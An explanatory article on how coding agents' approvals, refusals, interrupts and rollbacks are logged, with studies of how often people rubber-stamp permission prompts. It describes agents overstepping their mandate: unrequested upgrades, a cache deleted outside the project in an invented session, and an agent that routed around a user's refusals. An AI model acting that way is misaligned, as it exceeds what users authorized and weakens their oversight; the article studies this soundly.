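# Acceptance, rejection and rollback records from interactive AI coding agents

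## What can the user of a coding agent refuse, stop or undo?

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a request in a software project by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, contrasts this with a chat assistant, which only returns text that the user has to apply by hand. Programmers mainly run coding agents inside a code editor, as with GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), or in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, as with Claude Code. In both settings, the user can refuse an action before it happens, stop the agent partway through or restore the files afterwards, and the software often records that the user did so.

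The finished change leaves out whatever the user discarded along the way, which can include things the agent did, or tried to do, that nobody had asked for.

### From request to pull request

A language model on its own produces text. The program around it, which Anthropic calls the harness, gives it access to files and a way to run commands, applies permission rules, and calls the model in a loop. The harness passes the user's request to the model, which replies with a tool call, meaning one action such as opening a file or running a shell command. The harness runs the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

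A turn starts with the user's message and ends when the model answers without calling another tool, which returns control to the user. Most of what happens in between doesn't involve the user. Liu, Qiu and colleagues analyzed GitHub Copilot traces from June 2026 in *Agentic Coding in the Wild* and found that the agent itself had triggered 87% of the model calls.

The changed files stay on the user's machine until somebody commits them. A commit is a saved set of selected changes in the project's version history, which most projects keep with a program called Git. A pull request then proposes merging one or more commits into the shared project, usually after a colleague has reviewed them. Reviewers see the commits but not the turns that produced them.

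### Where the user can step in

Some sessions start in Claude Code's plan mode, where the agent explores the project and writes a proposal. In most sessions, the harness blocks edits to the source until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic, the user can approve it and let the agent proceed without routine questions, approve it but check each edit by hand, or send it back for more planning. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. Plan mode differs little between the terminal and Anthropic's extension for VS Code. In the terminal, however, Shift+Tab normally switches between modes but approves the plan while the approval question is open, so a logged approval can be accidental.

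A permission prompt asks the user whether a tool call may run. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access. A looser mode lets the agent edit, move and delete files in the working directory without asking, but still asks before most other commands. From the start, editor agents required approval for a different set of actions. Microsoft's *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (2025) described an agent that needed approval for terminal commands and had an undo button for unwanted edits. In Microsoft's Visual Studio, Copilot asks before it runs a terminal command or uses a tool that is not built in.

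Often the user sees no approval prompt. In current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions start by default in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Reads and most edits inside the working directory skip this review. If the classifier blocks an action, the user can approve it afterwards from a list. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the ordinary prompts return. These blocks are worth keeping separate from rejections, because the user never gave an opinion.

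Editors and terminals differ most in how the user reviews an edit. In a terminal session in Manual mode, the user approves or rejects an edit before it reaches the file. In VS Code with Copilot, the edit is already on disk when the user reviews it, and a test run will use it. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* describes such edits as pending. "Keep" clears the pending mark and "Undo" reverts the change. GitHub (2025) had introduced those two button names because they better described what the program was doing. So, strictly speaking, a user who rejects an edit in VS Code is rolling back a change that was already made.

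The editor also lets a user keep one change and undo the next, or keep or undo all the changes in a file or in the whole set at once. Visual Studio has separate keyboard shortcuts for accepting and rejecting a single change. But "Keep" is weak evidence that anybody read the code, since selecting a file for a commit automatically keeps its pending edits. The pending list also omits files that the agent changed through a shell command. When a user runs Claude or OpenAI's Codex inside VS Code's main window, the editor shows a comparison of old and new text but no Keep and Undo buttons for pending edits.

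The user can interrupt the agent without waiting for it to ask a question. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. In an editor, the stop control is in the chat panel, which also shows the tool calls. Stopping a run does not undo what the agent has already done.

The user can also correct the agent less disruptively, by sending it a message. In Anthropic's terminal interface, the user can type a correction while the agent is busy. The interface holds the message until the current tool calls finish, and the agent then reads it and adjusts within the same turn. Otherwise, the user can wait for the turn to end and write a follow-up. In one of VS Code's windows, the user can attach comments to particular lines of a change and send them to the agent. In sessions that support it, the user can also reword an earlier request. VS Code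 then reverts the file changes made since that request and sends the new wording.

Both kinds of agent let the user undo changes by returning to a checkpoint, a saved earlier state of the files. In Claude Code, the user presses Esc twice or asks the agent to undo. In VS Code, the user picks an earlier request and restores its checkpoint, which also removes the later part of the conversation. Neither agent's undo reverses a deployment, a change to a remote database or any other effect outside the files it saved.

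The last decision is what to commit. Claude Code commits if the user asks it to, and in VS Code a kept edit stays uncommitted until someone selects it. Both end in the same version history. A user who dislikes a file can leave it out of the commit without telling the agent or pressing a reject button.

### What makes an action unrequested

An action is unrequested if the user's request doesn't cover it and the request doesn't evidently require it. The request has to include more than the latest message, or much ordinary programming would count as unrequested. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) use the term "effective mandate" for what a reasonable user would believe they had authorized. This includes the literal request, any stated limits, any loose permission such as "clean it up while you're in there", and approvals given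 earlier in the session. They then ask whether the task strictly required each action, whether a reasonable user who read all its effects would be surprised or annoyed, and whether it crossed a stated limit or only an unspoken expectation. Adding a missing import or updating a call that the fix would otherwise break is necessary collateral, while refactoring the rest of the module is an expansion, even if the result is good.

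Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal version. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. An action $op$ is overeager when

$$op \notin A \;\land\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

An action counts under the formula if it lies outside the authorized set and either changes something or reads from a list of sensitive places, such as stored keys or the user's command history. Reading an unrelated source file therefore does not count. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and marks an agent down for inspecting files beyond the required set. This difference matters little for records of user decisions, since ordinary reads inside a project rarely trigger an approval prompt. The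 difficult part of the formula is $A$, the authorized set. As Qu and colleagues point out, users seldom list what is off-limits, so somebody has to infer the unstated limits.

Agents often infer the wrong request from a question. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The developer was asking only for an explanation, but the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the document's format. The developer wanted landscape throughout.

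A test file added to a bug fix is harder to judge. Suppose the user asks for a fix to a date parser, and the agent also writes a new file of tests for it. The fix works without the file, so the file isn't strictly necessary. But many programmers would be more surprised by a fix without a test than by a fix with one. In Do and colleagues' benchmark, the same file can pass or fail depending on how the task is worded. The benchmark flags any unrequested new file that the agent leaves behind, but when the task is to test a function, it allows a separate test set-up if the agent needs one.

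Under the definition above, whether the test file counts as unrequested depends on the project's habits as well as the conversation. If the project's written instructions call for tests, or its earlier fixes regularly included them, the request evidently requires the file. If the user said to touch only the parser, the file is unrequested and violates a stated limit. With neither kind of evidence, the file is unrequested, but only mildly so. A temporary script that the agent deletes when finished does not count as unrequested.

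A user may also be glad to keep a test file they didn't ask for, or may reject an edit they did request because it contains a bug. A rejection records that the user did not want the change, at least at the time, but not whether anyone had requested it.

### An invented session

In the following invented session, a developer uses a terminal agent in a mode that requires her approval for edits and commands. Weeks earlier, she set a standing rule that lets the project's "make" commands, short named scripts for routine jobs, run without approval.

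She writes that dates such as 31/12/2025 crash the parser and asks for a fix. The agent reads the parser and proposes a four-line edit, which she approves. In the same turn, it proposes running a formatting tool on three other files, and she refuses. In her second message she asks whether the tests pass. The agent starts upgrading the libraries the project depends on, using a make command, so no prompt appears. She notices the upgrade on the screen and presses Esc while the packages are still downloading.

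In her third message, she tells the agent to use the libraries already installed. It proposes a new configuration file for the tests, and she approves it mostly out of habit. It then runs another make command, which deletes a cache of build files in her home directory, outside the project. The tests pass. Looking over the files, she decides that the configuration file does not belong there and rewinds to the state before her third message. The rewind keeps the parser fix from the first turn but does not restore the cache, which she does not know was deleted. She commits the parser and opens a pull request.

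The session has three turns, the median length in the Copilot traces of Liu and colleagues. Of the agent's five actions, the user requested only the fix. The tests had run before without the configuration file, and work on a date parser doesn't require the other three actions. The table shows where each action would appear if every record were complete.

| Action | Log of user decisions | Full session transcript | File checkpoints | Pull request |
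|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser fix (kept) | Approval | Edit and approval | State before the edit | Yes |
| Reformatting of three files (rejected) | One refusal | Proposed command and refusal | Nothing | No |
| Dependency upgrade (interrupted) | Stop | Command, cut short | Nothing | No |
| Configuration file (rolled back) | Approval, then restore | Edit, perhaps the restore | State without the file | No |
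| Cache deletion (unnoticed) | No decision | Command and whatever it printed | Nothing | No |

A colleague who reviews the pull request sees four changed lines in one file and would reasonably think that the agent did as it was told. The log of decisions is far better, but it can also mislead. It shows one refusal for three files, and if it leaves out the restore, the configuration file counts as accepted work. The cache deletion, arguably the worst of the five, involved no decision to log, so a reader can find it only in the transcript, and only by knowing what that make command does.

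Transcripts of this kind are publicly available. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects sessions from developers who agreed to log them, including the prompts, the agent's responses and the tool calls, and links them to the resulting commits. The Copilot traces are much less detailed. They record the name of each tool and whether the call succeeded, but not its arguments, so the deletion would look like any other successful command.

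The choice of mode would also change the record. In auto mode, the parser edit and the configuration file would normally go through without a prompt, so the log would not contain the two approvals. The classifier would decide on the formatting command instead of the developer. Anthropic has the classifier block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, which should include the cache. But an action that matches a standing rule is generally settled before it reaches the classifier, so if the rule for make commands stayed in force, the cache would still be deleted, again without anyone deciding on it.

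## How do coding tools record and count these decisions?

Coding agents record only some of these decisions. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending data about a program's activity to a monitoring server. In Claude Code, this export is off until a developer or administrator turns it on, and the data then go to a server the customer chooses. Anthropic collects operational data through a separate channel.

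A metric in this system is a running count, such as the number of commits. An event records one occurrence, with its time and a set of labelled fields. Metrics are enough for a dashboard, but only events show where a refusal came in the sequence of the agent's actions. Claude Code can also export traces, still in beta, which show how long each step of a turn took.

### What Claude Code logs during a turn

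When the user sends a message, Claude Code emits a `user_prompt` event. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, this event and every later one until the next message carry the same random identifier, `prompt.id`. Filtering the log on one `prompt.id` therefore returns roughly one turn. The match may not be exact, because a correction sent while the agent is busy belongs to the same turn.

Claude Code emits a `tool_decision` event whenever a tool call is accepted or rejected. The event includes the tool's name, an identifier for the call (`tool_use_id`), the decision ("accept" or "reject") and a `source` field for who or what decided. By default it omits the details of the call, so the event for a rejected shell command includes the shell tool's name but not the command.

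If the call runs, a `tool_result` event follows that records the same `tool_use_id`, whether the call succeeded and how long it took. A refused call produces no `tool_result` event, so an analyst who uses only those events will find a rejection rate of zero.

Claude Code also keeps a counter named `claude_code.code_edit_tool.decision`. It goes up by one for each decision about the three tools that edit files directly, with labels for the tool, the decision, the source and the programming language. The counter evidently includes automatic decisions, because the source label can name a setting or a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point), although Anthropic describes it as counting the user's decisions to accept or reject an edit. It doesn't count changes the agent makes to files through a shell command. Anthropic leaves the `prompt.id` off all metrics because a new value for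 every message would make them unwieldy to store. The counter does carry a session identifier by default, so an analyst can use it to compare sessions but not turns.

In the date-parser session described earlier, the developer's approval of the four-line fix would produce an accept and a result, and add one to the edit counter. Her refusal of the formatting command would produce a reject but not change the counter, because the formatter was a shell command. The library upgrade ran under her standing rule, so Claude Code would log an accept without having asked her. No documented event records her pressing Esc. The configuration file would add a second accepted edit to the counter, and no documented mechanism subtracts it when she rewinds. Deleting the cache would produce another accept. A dashboard built on the counter would show two edits and 100% acceptance, even though she refused one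 action, stopped another and discarded the result of a third.

For more context, analysts can join the events to the session transcript, which Claude Code stores on the user's machine. Both contain the `tool_use_id`, and in newer versions they also share an identifier for each message. Anthropic warns that the transcript format changes between versions, so any release can break a working join. Claude Code also numbers the events, but the numbering restarts whenever the program does, while a resumed session keeps its old session identifier. A later event can therefore have a lower number than an earlier one in the same session. Sorting by time first avoids this problem.

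### Who or what decided

The `source` field has six possible values. Their meaning depends on whether a person is using Claude Code at the terminal or a program started it non-interactively, either with the `-p` option or through Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building on the agent.

| Source | Decision | Interactive terminal session | What differs in a non-interactive run |
|---|---|---|---|
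| `config` | Accept or reject | A rule, the permission mode or an earlier session-long grant settled the matter, or the tool is inherently safe | Includes permission requests that fail, for example because the calling program returns an invalid answer |
| `hook` | Accept or reject | A hook returned the decision | No documented difference |
| `user_permanent` | Accept | The user chose "Yes" and "don't ask again" | Includes every later call that matches the saved rule |
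| `user_temporary` | Accept | The user approved once, or granted file access for the rest of the session | Includes every later call that the grant covers |
| `user_abort` | Reject | The user dismissed the prompt without answering | Includes interruptions while a permission request is waiting |
| `user_reject` | Reject | The user chose "No" | Includes calls that match a deny rule in the user's settings |

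An accept is therefore weak evidence of approval until the analyst has checked its source. In an interactive session, `user_temporary` comes closest to a person looking at an action and agreeing to it, but it covers both a single yes and a grant for the rest of the session. With `config`, nobody was asked about that particular call. It covers harmless reads that never need permission, commands allowed by a rule somebody may have written months earlier, and edits that the current mode permits. According to Anthropic, the event doesn't indicate which of these applied.

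None of the six source values is specific to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. Its decisions are presumably recorded as `config`, along with decisions from standing rules, because `config` includes decisions based on the active permission mode. If so, a rejection with the source `config` may be a classifier block, and an analyst who counts every rejection as the user's will misattribute it.

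The `permission_mode_changed` event gives the old mode, the new mode and, usually, what triggered the change, which can help an analyst divide the `config` decisions by the mode in force at the time. But it appears only when the mode changes, so a session that stays in auto mode throughout won't produce one.

Traces also record how long a call waited for a permission decision. No one can read a 300-line edit in half a second, so a fast approval of a large change is good evidence that the user didn't review it. A long wait is harder to interpret, because the user may have been reading the edit or looking at another window.

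Pooling interactive and non-interactive runs can inflate the count of human decisions. Suppose a user saves a rule that allows the test command, and the agent runs that command 40 times in total. An interactive session will log one `user_permanent` and 39 `config` decisions, but a non-interactive run can log all 40 as `user_permanent`. A deny rule inflates refusals in the same way, since each match counts as a `user_reject`. Claude Code can label its data with how a session was launched, but this label is off by default for metrics. Anyone who plans to compare the two kinds of run should turn it on beforehand.

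The values have also changed meaning over time. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code used the label `user_reject` when a permission request failed, and when a non-interactive run was interrupted while a request was pending. A team that upgraded could therefore see recorded refusals fall without any change in what its developers did.

### Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot

Codex has a similarly named event, `codex.tool_decision`. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes it as recording whether the call was approved or denied, and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. It doesn't describe a breakdown as detailed as Claude Code's six sources.

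OpenAI receives more detailed counts of Codex users' decisions than its customers do. By default, Codex sends anonymous usage metrics to OpenAI, though users can turn this off. These metrics include `approval.requested`, which separates five outcomes: approved, approved with an amendment, approved for the session, denied and aborted. They also include `task.undo`, which counts undo actions, and counts of turns and tool calls that could serve as denominators. The documented list of metrics that Codex exports to a customer's own server contains neither `approval.requested` nor `task.undo`.

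Codex also requests permission for different actions than Claude Code does. In a version-controlled folder, it recommends a preset that lets the agent read files, make edits and run commands in the working directory without approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says the agent then needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Refusals in Codex will usually concern those actions, whereas refusals in Claude Code's Manual mode often concern ordinary edits. Comparing the two agents' rejection rates per permission prompt would therefore be close to meaningless.

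A Codex user can also hand eligible approval requests to a reviewer agent. If the reviewer times out or fails, the action doesn't run, even though neither the user nor the reviewer objected. OpenAI's documentation lists only the configuration and the user as sources of a decision, but a March 2026 change to Codex's code added a separate label for the automatic reviewer.

Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, records the decision and the outcome in one event. Users turn on telemetry in a settings file, as Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* explains, and can send the data to their own Google Cloud account. The Chinese-language manual *Gemini CLI 使用手冊* lists four possible decision values for each `gemini_cli.tool_call` event: `accept`, `reject`, `auto_accept` and `modify`.

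This design makes a quick count of acceptances less error-prone, because automatic approvals have their own value and aren't counted as user approvals unless the analyst merges the two. The `modify` value separates out cases where a user changes a proposed action before allowing it, which neither accepts nor refuses the original. Claude Code has no such value. If a permission decision rewrites the call, the details logged with the decision may differ from those logged with the result, but only customers who have turned on detailed logging can see the difference.

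In VS Code, GitHub Copilot's records mainly cover edits. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* lists a counter for accept and reject decisions, down to individual hunks (blocks of neighbouring changed lines). A second counter tracks whole files as accepted, rejected or saved. Other metrics count the lines from accepted edits and measure code survival. GitHub also describes an event that records whether the user accepted or rejected an agent's edit.

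A user who keeps four hunks in a file and undoes the fifth could therefore add five decisions to one counter and one outcome to the other. It is not obvious how the value "saved" fits into an acceptance rate, so the analyst has to decide whether to include it. If Copilot counts the edits that VS Code keeps automatically before a commit, some accepts will come from people who never pressed "Keep".

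According to AWS's *Analyzing GitHub Copilot Usage with CloudWatch and OpenTelemetry*, Copilot's VS Code extension emits about 20 metrics, while its terminal program emits only five. Those five cover tokens, model response times, tool use and agent turns, but none counts acceptances or refusals. A Copilot rejection rate computed from these metrics therefore covers only editor users.

| Agent | Record of the decision | Values | How automatic approval appears |
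|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `tool_decision` event, plus a counter for three editing tools | accept, reject | Source `config` or `hook` |
| Codex, customer's server | `codex.tool_decision` event | approved, denied | Source is the configuration |
| Codex, metrics sent to OpenAI | `approval.requested` counter | Five outcomes | Counts approval requests only |
| Gemini CLI | `gemini_cli.tool_call` event | accept, reject, auto_accept, modify | Own value, `auto_accept` |
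| Copilot in VS Code | Separate counters for edit decisions and file outcomes | accept, reject; accepted, rejected, saved | Edit is on disk before review |
| Copilot in the terminal | No accept or reject metric | None | Not counted |

### Rates and their denominators

"Rejection rate per prompt" is an unfortunate phrase, because `prompt.id` refers to the user's message while the rate normally refers to permission prompts. Let $N$ be the number of tool calls the agent proposes, $Q$ the number of permission prompts the user sees and $R$ the number the user explicitly refuses. Then

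$$r_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{R}{Q}, \qquad r_{\text{call}} = \frac{R}{N} = r_{\text{prompt}} \cdot \frac{Q}{N}$$

The factor $Q/N$ is the share of calls that reach the user at all. It depends mostly on settings.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 tool calls. A setting approves 150, and the other 50 produce permission prompts, of which the user rejects two. The rejection rate is 2/50, or 4%, per permission prompt and 2/200, or 1%, per call. In an interactive Claude Code session, the log might contain 150 accepts from `config`, 44 from `user_temporary`, 4 from `user_permanent` and 2 rejections from `user_reject`. Counting only the decision field gives an acceptance rate of 99%, which includes the 150 calls approved by the setting. The user approved 48 of the 200 calls, or 24%.

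The rejection rate depends on whether dismissed prompts are counted. If the user had closed one of the other 48 prompts without answering, Claude Code would have logged it as a rejection with the source `user_abort`. The rate per permission prompt would then be 4% for explicit refusals and 6% for all rejections. Either figure is defensible as long as the author specifies which one it is.

Suppose the user loosens the settings so that only 10 of the same 200 calls produce a prompt. If the two refused calls are still among those 10, the rate per permission prompt rises from 4% to 20%, while the rate per call stays at 1%. If the looser settings let those two calls run without a prompt, both rates drop to zero. The agent proposed the same actions in all three cases, and the user's opinion of them needn't have changed, so a trend in either rate is hard to interpret without the number of automatic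 approvals.

For turns and sessions, the useful measure is the share with at least one refusal:

$$r_{\text{turn}} = \frac{\text{turns with at least one refusal}}{\text{all turns}}, \qquad r_{\text{session}} = \frac{\text{sessions with at least one refusal}}{\text{all sessions}}$$

Suppose the 200 calls took place over 20 turns in five sessions. If both refusals fell in the same turn, 5% of turns and 20% of sessions contain a refusal. If they fell in different sessions, the figures are 10% and 40%. Per-session rates look alarming mainly because a session contains many chances to refuse something, and longer sessions contain more.

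Counting by turn avoids counting the same disagreement more than once. When a user refuses a command, the agent may propose a slightly different version, and if the user refuses that too, the log holds two refusals. However, turns in which the agent only answers a question contain nothing to refuse and lower the refusal rate, so a study should state whether it included them.

The per-line refusal rate is the number of lines in refused edits divided by the number of lines in all proposed edits. If the agent in the example proposed 1,000 changed lines, and the two refusals were a 300-line edit and a shell command, the rate is 30%. One large refused edit can largely determine this rate, and refused commands are not counted.

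It is also the hardest rate to obtain. Claude Code's line counter counts lines added or removed, so it leaves out code the user refused before it reached the file. The `tool_decision` event has no documented field for the size of an edit. A customer could recover the refused text by exporting the full requests to the model, but that captures entire conversations.

Copilot's usage reports count an agent's edits as lines added or deleted but leave them out of the totals for suggested lines, according to GitHub's *lines of code metrics*. Dividing added lines by suggested lines would therefore include agent edits in the numerator but not the denominator, and the result could exceed 100%. One of GitHub's sample records for agent mode has 12 code generations, 86 suggested lines and no acceptances. The 86 lines are code shown in the chat panel, and the agent's edits to files are counted under a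 separate heading, so the lack of acceptances doesn't mean the user rejected those edits.

### Interventions with no documented event

The records become less complete once the user acts outside a permission prompt. Anthropic documents no event for restoring a checkpoint in Claude Code. The `user_prompt` event records the names of built-in commands the user types, so a typed rewind command might leave a trace there, though the documentation doesn't mention this case. Users can also rewind by pressing Esc twice, which involves no typed command. OpenAI's `task.undo` is the clearest documented count of undo actions among these agents, but it has no field for which change the user undid or how large it was.

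When a user asks the agent to undo its work, the figures become misleading, which is worse than having none. The agent reverts the files with further edits or commands, and Claude Code logs each one that runs as an accept. An edit and its reversal can then appear as two accepted edits, with both the additions and the removals counted as activity in the lines-of-code total.

Claude Code also has no documented record of the user deleting the agent's function in the editor, restoring a file with Git in another terminal window, or leaving a file out of a commit, since the agent isn't involved. Claude Code does count the commits it makes itself. With detailed logging on, recent versions also record each of these commits' identifiers, so an analyst can look up a commit and compare its contents with what the agent wrote. This record doesn't include commits the developer makes by hand.

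The logs record only some interruptions. They record a `user_abort` when the user dismisses a permission prompt, but no documented event records the user pressing Esc while a command is running. An analyst could look for these interruptions by searching for accepted calls that never produced a result, but a crash might leave the same pattern.

When a user sends a correction as a message, the tool logs an event, but by default the event contains only the length of the message. "No, put that back" and "now add a chart" look nearly the same in such a log. Approving a plan normally takes the session out of plan mode, which Claude Code logs as a change of permission mode. Sending the plan back for more work leaves the mode unchanged, so that event doesn't record rejected plans.

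## How often do people refuse a proposed action, and what does an approval show?

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published these figures when it announced that a classifier, instead of the user, would review actions by default on several of its subscription plans. It took the 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

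The article doesn't give the number of prompts or the period these rates cover, and it doesn't define a rejection. The two shares for prompts add up to 100%, so prompts that users closed without answering were either left out or counted in one of the shares. The 39% presumably includes plans that users sent back for more work.

### Why users refuse plans more often than commands

Anthropic's explanation is habit, and many developers describe their own behavior that way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, one of whom said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." They then surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said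 they had become less careful over time.

These are self-reports from volunteers, who probably overstate how carefully they read. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported less careful reading in a much smaller group. Of the 16 agent users screened for its experiment, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. An "Always Allow" in a log may therefore be weaker evidence of trust than a single approval, even though it looks like a stronger commitment.

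But a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if only 3% deserved a refusal, and Anthropic grants that most of the commands are probably harmless. Many people also read selectively. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Someone who approves test runs with little scrutiny but reads every deletion would have a high approval rate and still be reviewing fairly sensibly.

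Plans are also easier to judge, since they are written in ordinary language and the user can compare them with what they asked for. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, compared what different approval dialogues show the user. Plans and previews of changed lines gave the most information, and a raw command on a single line, which is what most prompts in deployed products contain, gave the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that such a prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

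Revising a plan also takes little effort, because the agent hasn't changed any source files yet. Refusing a command interrupts work in progress, and the agent may then propose a slightly different command that needs another decision.

Plans also cover more ground than commands. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection is

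$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

which happens to match Anthropic's figure for plans. The steps of a real plan aren't independent, and few users send back a whole plan over one minor objection, so this calculation doesn't explain the gap. It does show that a user who was equally careful with both could produce rates about this far apart. In addition, people who ask for a plan first are often people who want to review one. The gap between 3% and 39% is weak evidence of habit on its own. It would be more informative to show people a command they clearly ought to refuse.

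### The study of 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, would refuse a dangerous command. The testers knew the work as a coding study and used a test environment, not their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

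Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, which blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the tester and the classifier both allowed 110 commands, about one in ten.

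The study used a dangerous command each time, so this result can't be explained by most commands being harmless. It supports Anthropic's view that people often approve actions with little scrutiny. It less clearly supports fatigue as the cause, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session, so most of the problem existed before they had seen many prompts. The testers may have brought the habit from other work, had trouble reading shell commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered.

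The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by working faster and reading less. Some decline over a session is still plausible. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a formative study of software engineers using a coding agent, found that their engagement consistently declined as tasks progressed.

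The testers were probably less careful than they would have been at work, since they weren't protecting their own code. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Both effects are hard to estimate. Random sampling error is a smaller concern, at about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It commissioned the study and published the result in the announcement of the feature that the study favored. The article doesn't list the commands or report how often testers refused ordinary ones, and a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that figure for the classifier. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by employees. There is no matching figure for the testers, so the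 comparison between people and the classifier covers how well they catch dangerous commands but not how well they allow safe ones.

The test's main limitation for studying unrequested actions is that it concerned dangerous actions. A user may have asked for a dangerous action, such as deleting a database, and an unwanted one, such as reformatting three extra files, can be harmless. A developer who is poor at spotting destructive shell commands might still notice when the agent edits a file unrelated to the request.

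### Approving actions outside the request

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people refuse actions that go beyond the task. The study had 113 US participants, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and banking. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, and the other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions, went beyond it.

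In one group, 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They refused about 60% of the 238 actions outside the task and approved the other 96 (40.3%). They refused about 6% of the actions the task required, and the other 94.1% went ahead.

This is far better than the paid testers did. The prompts may account for much of the difference, because they described each action in plain language and included the amount, recipient or data involved. Participants also saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third were for actions outside the task, a much higher share than a programmer would normally expect. The result suggests that people can recognize an unrequested action if the prompt explains it, but 60% is probably too optimistic for a developer approving shell commands.

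Yan also tested two arrangements in which participants decided on fewer actions themselves. In one, a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and left ten to the participant, including all seven outside the task. In the other, participants first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and decided case by case only when their rule was "ask". The table gives the approvals for each action outside the task.

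| Action outside the task | Asked about every action | Model approved some actions first | Asked under own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 18 of 44 | 15 of 23 |
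| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |
| All seven actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Almost everybody approved the phone call, which was unrequested but looked helpful. Far fewer approved the public post. People seem to have judged whether they minded the action rather than whether they had asked for it. Users may therefore approve an action they didn't request but are happy to have, just as a developer may keep an extra test file.

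Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter either. Participants who saw ten prompts approved slightly more of the actions outside the task than those who saw 18. Participants with standing rules approved the most, but that comparison is less reliable because each of them saw only the actions that their own rules left for them to decide. The session was also too short to measure the effect of fatigue over a working day.

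People sometimes approve an action minutes after saying the assistant should never do it. Before the task, participants said whether the assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group later received a prompt for an action they had answered "never" to, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of developers said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. But their approvals are often broader than the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others too. It stayed within its permissions, so a log would contain an approval covering the extra changes.

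Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. Another interviewee, who was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, refused several requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Current logs mostly record refusals of single actions. If a user refuses a command and the agent then achieves the same effect with a permitted one, the log contains a refusal and an approval, even though the refusal didn't prevent the unwanted result.

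### What is known about accepted edits

There is less public data on agents' edits. In the broadest study, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago analyzed tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) summarizes the study on Cursor's website. For each additional standard deviation of work experience, developers' acceptance rate for the agent's edits was higher by about 6% of the average rate. If the average were 50%, that would be an increase of about 3 percentage points.

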